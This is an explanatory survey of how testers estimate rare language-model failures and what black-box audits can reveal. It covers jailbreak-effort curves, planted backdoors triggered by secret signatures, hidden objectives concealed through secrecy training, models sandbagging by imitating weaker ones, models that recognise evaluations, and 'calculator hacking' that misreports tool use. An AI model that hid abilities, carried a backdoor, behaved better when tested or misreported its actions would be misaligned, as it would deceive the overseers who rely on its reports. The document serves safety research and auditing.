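Most search methods used on language models do change during testing. Suppose the tester follows up the 12 failure types seen only once by sending the prompt behind each one another 20 times, and ten of the failures recur. Two types have now been seen only once, so the estimate falls from 0.12% to 2/10,240, or about 0.02%. But the tester hasn't tried any new prompts, so the chance that a fresh prompt from the generator shows a new type hasn't changed.

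Adaptive search can also find a whole new area at once. Just before the six-hour mark in Böhme's example, the fuzzer seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths. It then found many more, and the later estimate of the total was 5,408. Böhme expected this kind of bias to fade in long campaigns. But a later paper, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" when the search is adaptive, and that an engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* proposes correcting forecasts by using the collected data to simulate many campaigns that don't adapt.

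A tester can avoid the problem by dividing the query budget. If 3,000 of the 10,000 queries are independent prompts from a fixed generator and none produces a given failure, those queries alone support an upper bound of 0.1% on that failure's rate. The other 7,000 can go to adaptive search. Any failure the adaptive search finds is real, but the search's success rate shouldn't be included in the estimate.

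### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots what a campaign has found against the effort used. For a broad campaign, this could be the number of failure types against the number of prompts. The example campaign's curve ends at 40 types with a slope of about 1.2 new types per 1,000 prompts. This slope is the Good–Turing estimate in another form.

Böhme also gives a way to extend such a curve. With n prompts so far, f₁ types seen once and an estimated f₀ types unseen, m more prompts should reveal about

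f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n f₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

new types. With f₀ = f₁ = 12, another 10,000 prompts should reveal about 7.6, so doubling the budget would raise the total from 40 to about 48. Böhme tested the method on the share of a program's statements that the fuzzer had run. In 8 of 11 cases the forecast was within one percentage point. The worst miss was a forecast of 71.7% when the true figure was 83.3%, because the adaptive fuzzer had suddenly found new territory.

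*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) plots discovery curves for AI agents that use tools. Other models tried to talk an agent into completing 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. They tried up to ten strategies, each lasting up to ten turns, on each of the 176 prompts and moved on from a prompt after the first success. The curves show the share of prompts for which at least one strategy had worked by each point in testing.

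A prompt that survives all ten strategies is recorded as "not broken by strategy ten", because an eleventh might have worked. Statisticians call such a case censored. Talokar and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which can also handle cases that drop out early, such as a run that stops after four strategies because its funding ends. Here, every surviving prompt reaches the same ten-strategy limit, so the method gives the share of prompts broken so far.

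They summarise each curve by adding up its height at every step. Suppose models A and B both give way on 60% of tasks within ten strategies. If A gives way to the first strategy on all of those tasks, its curve adds up to 10 × 0.6 = 6. If B gives way on another 6% of tasks at each step, its curve adds up to 0.06 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 3.3. The attacker's final success rate is the same for both models, but A takes much less effort to break.

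Talokar and colleagues also scored how much of each harmful task the agent carried out, from 0 to 100, and kept the best attempt.

| Model | One direct request | Up to 5 strategies | Up to 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

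The second five strategies added three to five points for every model, so none of the scores had clearly levelled off. The order of the models was the same at both budgets. But a test with one direct request would have ranked Gemini 3 Flash as the most compliant, although it came third under sustained pressure. These curves cover only tasks chosen in advance, so even a flat curve would give no evidence about harms that weren't on the list.

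### When performance still rises with the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in tests of hacking ability. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise and a simulated industrial control system that takes seven. When AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

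A fixed budget was less of a problem with older models, which often got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. Working with the company Irregular, AISI found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. It still caps some tests at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the latest models succeed so often that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what these models can do.

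A tester who reports that a model failed to break into a network should therefore state the budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that if performance is still improving at the largest feasible budget, the report should call the result a lower bound on the model's ability. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $5 and works 1% of the time, a success costs $500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

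The 0.03% upper bound has the same limitation. It applies to single replies in fresh conversations. Sending more prompts of this kind would lower the bound, but no number of them would show what the model does after 50 million tokens of work on one task.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A service that handles a billion requests a day will produce failures too rare for any test to catch directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict these failures from a much smaller sample. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to that prompt would show the unwanted behaviour. This probability can differ enormously between prompts that look equally safe when each is tried once.

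As a tester tries more prompts, the worst one found so far tends to get worse. Jones and colleagues found that this often follows a regular pattern. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in a much larger set. Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor.

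For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or by a factor of 0.75. The worst of 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%. A tester whose worst prompt worked one time in 1,000 could warn the company that some users would probably find one that works one time in 50.

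Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that close can help a company decide whether a risk needs attention before release.

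Most of these experiments used token probabilities to calculate the chance of one specific harmful sentence, so they needed grey-box access. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test by sampling replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which requires only query access. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or about a million in total. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

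The forecasts rely on only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. They also assume that future users will send the same kinds of prompts and won't adapt to the model's replies, which is unrealistic for a determined attacker. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of requests, but they checked it only on sets up to about a thousand times as large as the sample.

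*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a rare harmful reply to a single prompt with far fewer samples than direct sampling needs. The method alters the model's activations to make an unsafe version, samples from that version, and reweights the results. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case. The method needs white-box access, so only the developer or someone with a local copy of the model can use it.

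### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses real conversations instead of a generator, so the measured rates should be closer to what users will see. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
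2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
5. After release, make the same measurements on real conversations with the new model and compare.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised these forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

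| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Real rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 times too low |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 times too high |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times too low |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3 times too low |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |

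Calculator hacking means that a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A company that relied on the forecast would have expected this problem to be rare, but it was fairly common. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the tools behaved. When they compared conversations from different releases in the same simulated environment, the largest error was only a factor of about 2.5, which is encouraging for later versions.

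Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates barely moved. Where rates did move, the simulation had a smaller error in 8 of 11 cases.

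After GPT-5.4's release, an automated audit of about 700,000 real replies found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues concluded that no new kind occurred in more than 0.00286% of replies. The simpler calculation, 3/700,000, gives about 0.0004%. Their figure is higher because they assume only that the audit will detect a kind that appears at least ten times, and because they allow for up to ten unseen kinds. A kind expected to appear about 20 times has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, and 20/700,000 is 0.00286%. At a million replies a day, a kind occurring at that rate would appear about 29 times daily. By the same standard, the example campaign's bound would be 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

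Even this depends on the audit finding every type that appears ten times, and the evidence for that is thin. Williams and colleagues showed that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is one fairly common behaviour they already knew about. They also point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Its chance of appearing would be about 10%.

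Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time. Anyone with API access could do this, though they would have to judge the replies without seeing the model's reasoning. A model is also less likely to recognise real conversations as a test.

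### RARETRAP

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues introduced RARETRAP, which reaches rare failures through a series of less severe ones, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026). They measured the chance that a model writes an extremely long reply, which can be expensive. On ten of their twelve models, they also measured the chance that it repeats itself almost endlessly.

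Let F₁ be a mild event, such as a reply of over 500 tokens, and let F₂, F₃ and so on be ever more severe ones, up to the target event Fₘ. Every reply in a later group also belongs to all the earlier ones, so

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes four steps that each have a probability of about 1 in 10 and are easy to measure.

1. RARETRAP draws 1,000 prompts at random, sends them to the model and keeps the 10% with the longest replies. The shortest of these sets the first threshold.
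2. It makes small random changes to the surviving prompts to produce 900 new ones. It keeps a change only if the new reply still passes the threshold. It chooses the changes so that the resulting set stands in for fresh random prompts that happen to pass.
3. It again keeps the longest 10%, which sets a higher threshold, and repeats the process until at least 10% of the replies reach the target.

If n_F of the N prompts in the last set reach the target, the estimate is

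estimated probability = 0.1ᵐ⁻¹ × n_F / N

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the target was 6,000 tokens. The thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and about 233 of the last 1,000 prompts reached the target. The estimated probability of reaching the target is 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 0.023%. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of independent prompts would on average have produced fewer than one such reply.

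Unlike an ordinary adaptive search, RARETRAP can estimate probabilities, because it accounts for how much it has narrowed the set of prompts at each step. It only needs to send prompts to the target and read the replies. It creates each prompt by using a separate small model, the surrogate, to turn 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens. The table shows the estimated chance of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens for all 12 models, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

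| Model | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning effort) | 1.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | 0.034% |

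Eshra and colleagues warn that these percentages should be read as controlled comparisons, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Almost nobody sends a chatbot a string of 40 tokens picked by this method. The results can also depend heavily on the surrogate, because changing it changes the prompts. The probability for GPT-OSS-20B was 1.8% with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, but 30.5% when the prompts came from GPT-OSS-20B's own token data.

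The comparison between hosted and local models is also uneven. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its low figure partly reflects the filter. Nearly all the GPT-5.4 replies that reached the token limit contained no visible text, because hidden reasoning had used all the tokens.

Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates against direct sampling. Each estimate, averaged over five runs, fell within the margin of error of the direct sampling. They didn't check estimates for much rarer events, where small errors at each step could multiply.

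The method also needs a graded measure of severity. Reply length is ideal, and for wrong doses of medicine a tester could use the size of the error. But some failures are all-or-nothing, such as giving out someone's address. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead scores how close a conversation seems to a failure, using the hidden states of Llama Guard, an open judge model. A tester can run Llama Guard locally, so this doesn't require access to the target's internals. But the score needs labelled examples of the failure, which a tester doesn't have if the failure has never appeared.

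## What can queries not reveal?

Sending more prompts gives a tester a more precise failure rate, but no number of prompts will answer every question about a model. In their 2024 paper on audits (structured evaluations of whether a system meets set criteria), Casper and colleagues argue that people who see only a model's replies will miss some serious problems and misunderstand others. Researchers have since planted secrets in models and asked auditors to find them, and the results support only part of this argument.

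### The case against black-box audits

Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that these guesses are unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. For instance, the example campaign's upper bound of 0.03% applies only if future prompts resemble those from the generator.

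The choice of prompts can also mislead auditors. Suppose a hiring model shortlists men and women at equal rates overall, but marks down women who mention parental leave and favours other women enough to make up the difference. An auditor who compares only the overall rates would call the model fair. A developer who knows the test prompts in advance can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

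Queries reveal little about why a model gave an answer. A language model's explanation of its own decision often doesn't match how it reached that decision. Auditors can instead change the input and watch the output, but Casper and colleagues warn that this often fails to identify the real cause. The warning is too strong for simple cases. An auditor who finds that a model gives wrong doses when weights are in pounds, but not when they are in kilograms, knows when the error occurs, though not how the model produces it.

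Developers who don't know why a model fails may correct only the bad replies that auditors found and leave the underlying fault in place. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a little further training on harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

Casper and colleagues illustrate what white-box access adds with the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. The auditor can use queries to compare replies to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that the model doesn't pander. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which label the user had given. But a capable model's activations probably encode what a user has just said whether or not the model panders, so this test would rarely rule out pandering.

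Some problems lie outside the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. No set of queries could have reliably revealed this material. Documents can also show whether a developer took shortcuts.

Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that some black-box attacks on language models compete with white-box ones. They also suggest giving auditors more access without handing over the weights, by letting them run white-box analyses through a special API or work at the developer's offices.

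### Backdoors that queries can't find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, so it can tell any customer how to change a few digits of an application to guarantee approval. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the bank may be unable to discover the backdoor by testing.

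Let h be an honestly trained classifier that answers +1 or −1. A dishonest developer instead delivers a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. For any input x, someone with the key can compute a slightly different input x′ that reverses the answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm limited to querying the classifier can tell h̃ from h. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

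Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can add such a backdoor to any trained model if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier gives the answer the developer chose when the input contains a valid signature, and behaves normally otherwise. If a random input had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, 10,000 random prompts would have about a 3 × 10⁻³⁵ chance of triggering the backdoor. Adaptive search wouldn't help, because an almost valid signature gets the same response as no signature. The 0.03% upper bound on failures from random prompts would still be correct, but someone with the key could cause a failure every time.

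White-box access would help against this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model. Even that person couldn't produce an input that triggers it. They also construct backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor who has the weights and training data. The proofs for these backdoors cover only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer (one stage of computation between input and output), and rely on the difficulty of more specific mathematical problems.

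The theorems concern classifiers and dishonest developers. They don't show that any commercial language model has a backdoor, or that accidental failures are equally hard to find. But the owner of a hosted language model could add a backdoor without altering the model, by putting a signature check in ordinary software in front of it, and callers would find that backdoor no easier to detect.

A user can sometimes stop a backdoor from working without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that requires only queries, in which the user adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. It works under certain assumptions about the data, and only if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. A developer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works despite the defence.

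### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a secret objective that the researchers had planted in a language model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learned to exploit about 50 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score replies during training. For example, it added film recommendations to unrelated answers and wrote whole numbers with needless decimal places. Further training taught it to conceal the objective.

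Four teams investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes their success to access to the weights and training data, and reports that the team limited to an API failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. It also lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game doesn't show which mattered more.

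Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, which allowed many more attempts. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the company reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data won 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so the win rate may not apply to other models.

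Queries had even less chance of working on the December 2025 replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B. The model had been trained to resist attempts to extract its secret, and it almost never revealed the secret, even when the questioner already knew it. Two methods that had partly worked on the original model also failed. In one, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, and in the other it continues a text about the assistant in the third person. The third-person method had revealed relevant information in 11.4% of samples from the original model. At that rate, 20 samples would have a 91% chance of containing at least one clue, though an auditor would still have to recognise it. Both methods require control over the chat template, which many hosted services don't allow.

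### Later audits in which queries did better

AuditBench covers a wider range of secrets, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
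|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that has the target continue varied raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper model that has the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper model that supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, and changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

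The three best sets of tools, which used no information from inside the model, beat every white-box tool. In one case, the planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, but when the target wrote users' messages, many of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

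This is good evidence that auditors don't always need a model's internals, but it is less encouraging for ordinary API callers. The three best tools need control over the raw prompt or the start of the reply, so the 35.5% row applies to a caller restricted to chat. The agent also knew that each model had a planted behaviour, whereas a real auditor may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

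The advantage almost disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviours from example conversations and were then given the stronger of two kinds of secrecy training. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The white-box tools might also do better with a more capable auditor. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and often had useful evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

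Auditors did even worse with a narrower secret in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Query-based methods missed a planted loyalty, and detection rose only modestly once auditors knew whom the model favoured.

### Sandbagging

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing worse on a test than it could, which is called sandbagging. A company that underestimates a model may then release it with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. A second team had to identify which ones did.

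The second team first spent 160 hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. The first team had given the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made their transcripts look suspicious. Prompting didn't reliably expose the sandbaggers, because they had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes.

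In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether a model was doing it. A tester with only query access can't train the model.

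The first team had built its models to fool the auditors. In an earlier trial with simpler models, query-based methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger. A model that started sandbagging by itself might be easier to catch if, for example, it reasoned openly about its plan, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods. The exercise involved only one team of auditors, so it can't provide a general detection rate.

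### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. This possibility arose when Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI, Apollo presented the model with a situation in which high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn the tested ability. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task.

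Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that GPT-5.5 recognised an alignment evaluation in 52% of the sandbagging samples, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples. The correct answers are less reassuring if the model suspected that Apollo was checking for sandbagging, because it then had a reason to answer correctly. A caller who couldn't see the reasoning would have seen only the near-perfect scores.

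Suppose a model recognises a share a of test prompts as tests and never misbehaves on those, but fails at rate r on the rest. The tester will measure

observed failure rate = (1 − a) × r

If a is 52%, a true failure rate of 0.1% will appear as 0.048%, and the upper bound after 10,000 prompts without a failure will rise only from 0.03% to about 0.06%. If a is 99%, the bound will rise to 3%. Apollo's 52% comes from one unusual scenario, so it may not apply elsewhere, and testers can't measure a from replies unless the model mentions that it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) therefore concludes that black-box red teaming is still indispensable for finding failures, but that finding none is no longer strong evidence of safety.

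Testers can try to lower a by making tests more realistic. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested whether models cheat on coding tasks, and gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to work with. The realism score, which measures how hard it is to tell test transcripts from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models cheated about as often as before. This suggests that unrealistic tests hadn't been hiding much cheating, although the improved tests were still fairly easy to recognise.

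### Access, data and compute

Debates about audits usually focus on access, but auditors can also ask for more queries or more computing power. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published a comparison of all three. They trained small neural networks, called detectors here, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the target model each detector could access, how many queries or transcripts it received, and how many parameters it had.

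| Audit | Models audited | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |

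In the first audit, the detectors estimated the fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. With reasonably large detectors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Queries alone can measure the gap between groups because it is defined by the model's outputs. If a hiring model shortlists 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. An auditor who simply compares 50 men with 50 women will typically be off by about 0.10, or two-thirds of the gap. With 5,000 of each, the typical error falls to about 0.01.

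In the second audit, a dishonest developer replaced the model's answer with its answer to a similar input from the opposite class. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Detectors that saw only outputs had an AUROC of about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had, because a yes or no could be a plausible answer to either input.

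More access improved detection. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The average still reached only about 0.69, so even detectors with access to every layer made many mistakes. The result also depends on the model's output being only yes or no, which contains little information. Text contains more, and any reader would notice if a language model's developer replaced an answer about medicine with one about tax. The Rank-Based Uniformity Test can detect some substituted models from their text.

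For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which a system prompt told a model either to be truthful or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model otherwise answered the same question correctly. The detectors saw the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
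| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A detector with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts therefore did slightly better than one with 30 times as much data and no hidden layers. Each additional layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. The top row isn't purely black-box, because it includes detectors with access to token probabilities. Detectors given only the reply text scored from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma, so the value of more access depends on the model. For Mistral's model, more data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

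These scores apply to the kind of lie used in training. Goyal and colleagues tested the detectors on other kinds, such as a model denying knowledge because the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data generally made the detectors with hidden layers slightly worse on other kinds of lie, probably because they had learned details specific to the kind used in training.

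An auditor looking for unknown kinds of deception is in this harder position. Access to activations made familiar lies much easier to detect, but it didn't produce a general lie detector. Goyal and colleagues tested only one way of using each resource, and a better method might need less access or make better use of it.

### The case for query access as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because other material doesn't determine how a finished model behaves. Developers can train very different models on the same data, or with the same procedure or architecture. An auditor who reads all the documents but never queries the model may therefore reach the wrong conclusion about it.

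Query access also has practical advantages. Auditors can test a model before release and on situations that haven't yet occurred. They can use the same test on models with different designs, and keep using it when developers change a design. Querying a model is cheaper than inspecting it in detail and exposes fewer trade secrets.

Cen and Alur go too far when they say that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That holds only if the company serves auditors the same system as everyone else and the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. Cen also co-wrote the November 2026 study, whose second audit examines what happens when a developer reports false answers.

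Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access isn't always sufficient. It can't reveal a developer's intentions, which often matter in law, or whether the developer followed good practice. They describe how Facebook once gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. An auditor who had seen the ranking objective might have questioned it earlier.

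The two sides therefore disagree less than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. Both want auditors to have query access and think some audits need more. Cen and Alur would start with queries and add only the access that a particular question requires, partly because wider access puts trade secrets at risk. Casper and colleagues put more weight on failures that nobody has thought to ask about, and think that secure facilities and legal agreements can keep the risk of leaks low.

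### Which audit questions can outputs settle?

Outputs are the best evidence of what a system does. They are weaker evidence of what it could do, and weaker still of how it works or how the developer made it.

| Question | What outputs can establish |
|---|---|
| Does the system ever do this? | That it does, from one confirmed example, but not that it never does |
| How often does it fail on this kind of prompt? | A rate with a margin of error, if it treats tests like ordinary use |
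| Does it treat two groups differently? | The size of the gap for the cases tested |
| Can it perform this dangerous task? | That it can, if it succeeds. A failure may reflect inability, refusal, poor prompting or sandbagging |
| Does it have a secret objective or backdoor? | Sometimes that it does, but never that it doesn't |
| Why does it fail? | The conditions that trigger the failure, but not the mechanism |
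| What did the developer train it on? | Some of the text it memorised, but not the full contents of the training data |

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test in which the law sets the starting presumption. If the law presumes that a hiring model is fair, an auditor can overturn that presumption by showing a large enough gap in the model's outputs. If the law instead requires a developer to prove that a model has no backdoor, a query-only audit can't prove this, no matter how many queries it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues' results suggest that even full access to the weights might not be enough.

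## How does this match red teaming and auditing before release?

Red teams and auditors rely heavily on queries, but few of them have only query access. Staff who test their own company's product can ask a colleague what the system prompt says. Outside evaluators may get a version of the model that the public never sees, often for only a few days and under a contract that limits what they can publish. Results from either group therefore don't directly show what someone with an ordinary API key could do.

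### Red teaming a product

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) comes from the team that attacks the company's AI products. The team describes each test by the system, the actor, the actor's techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be an ordinary user who means no harm, so the scheme covers a wrong dose of medicine as well as a jailbreak. The team advises testers to start from the harm a particular product could do and work back to ways of causing it.

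That goal and the methods used to reach it are close to those of a broad campaign. One of Microsoft's eight lessons is that attackers don't need gradients to break an AI system, because hand-written prompts and other simple tricks often work. Another is that automation helps a team test more but can't replace people, who have to judge, for example, how a chatbot should answer a user in distress.

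The target is usually a whole product, so a finding may have little to do with the model. In one case, a video-processing application used an outdated component, and a specially made file could make the server send requests it should not have sent. The attacker only had to supply an input, but a tester who looked only for bad replies would have missed the flaw.

When a query turns up something odd, an internal team can investigate by other means, such as reading the source code or having a filter switched off. It also reports to people who can fix the flaw and send the product back for another round of testing. The public learns much less. Microsoft's paper describes five cases, which can't show how often its products fail, and Microsoft warns against treating red teaming as a benchmark. Microsoft also doesn't expect testing to make a system completely secure, so the realistic aim is to make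 an attack cost more than it is worth.

### What "black-box" means to an outside evaluator

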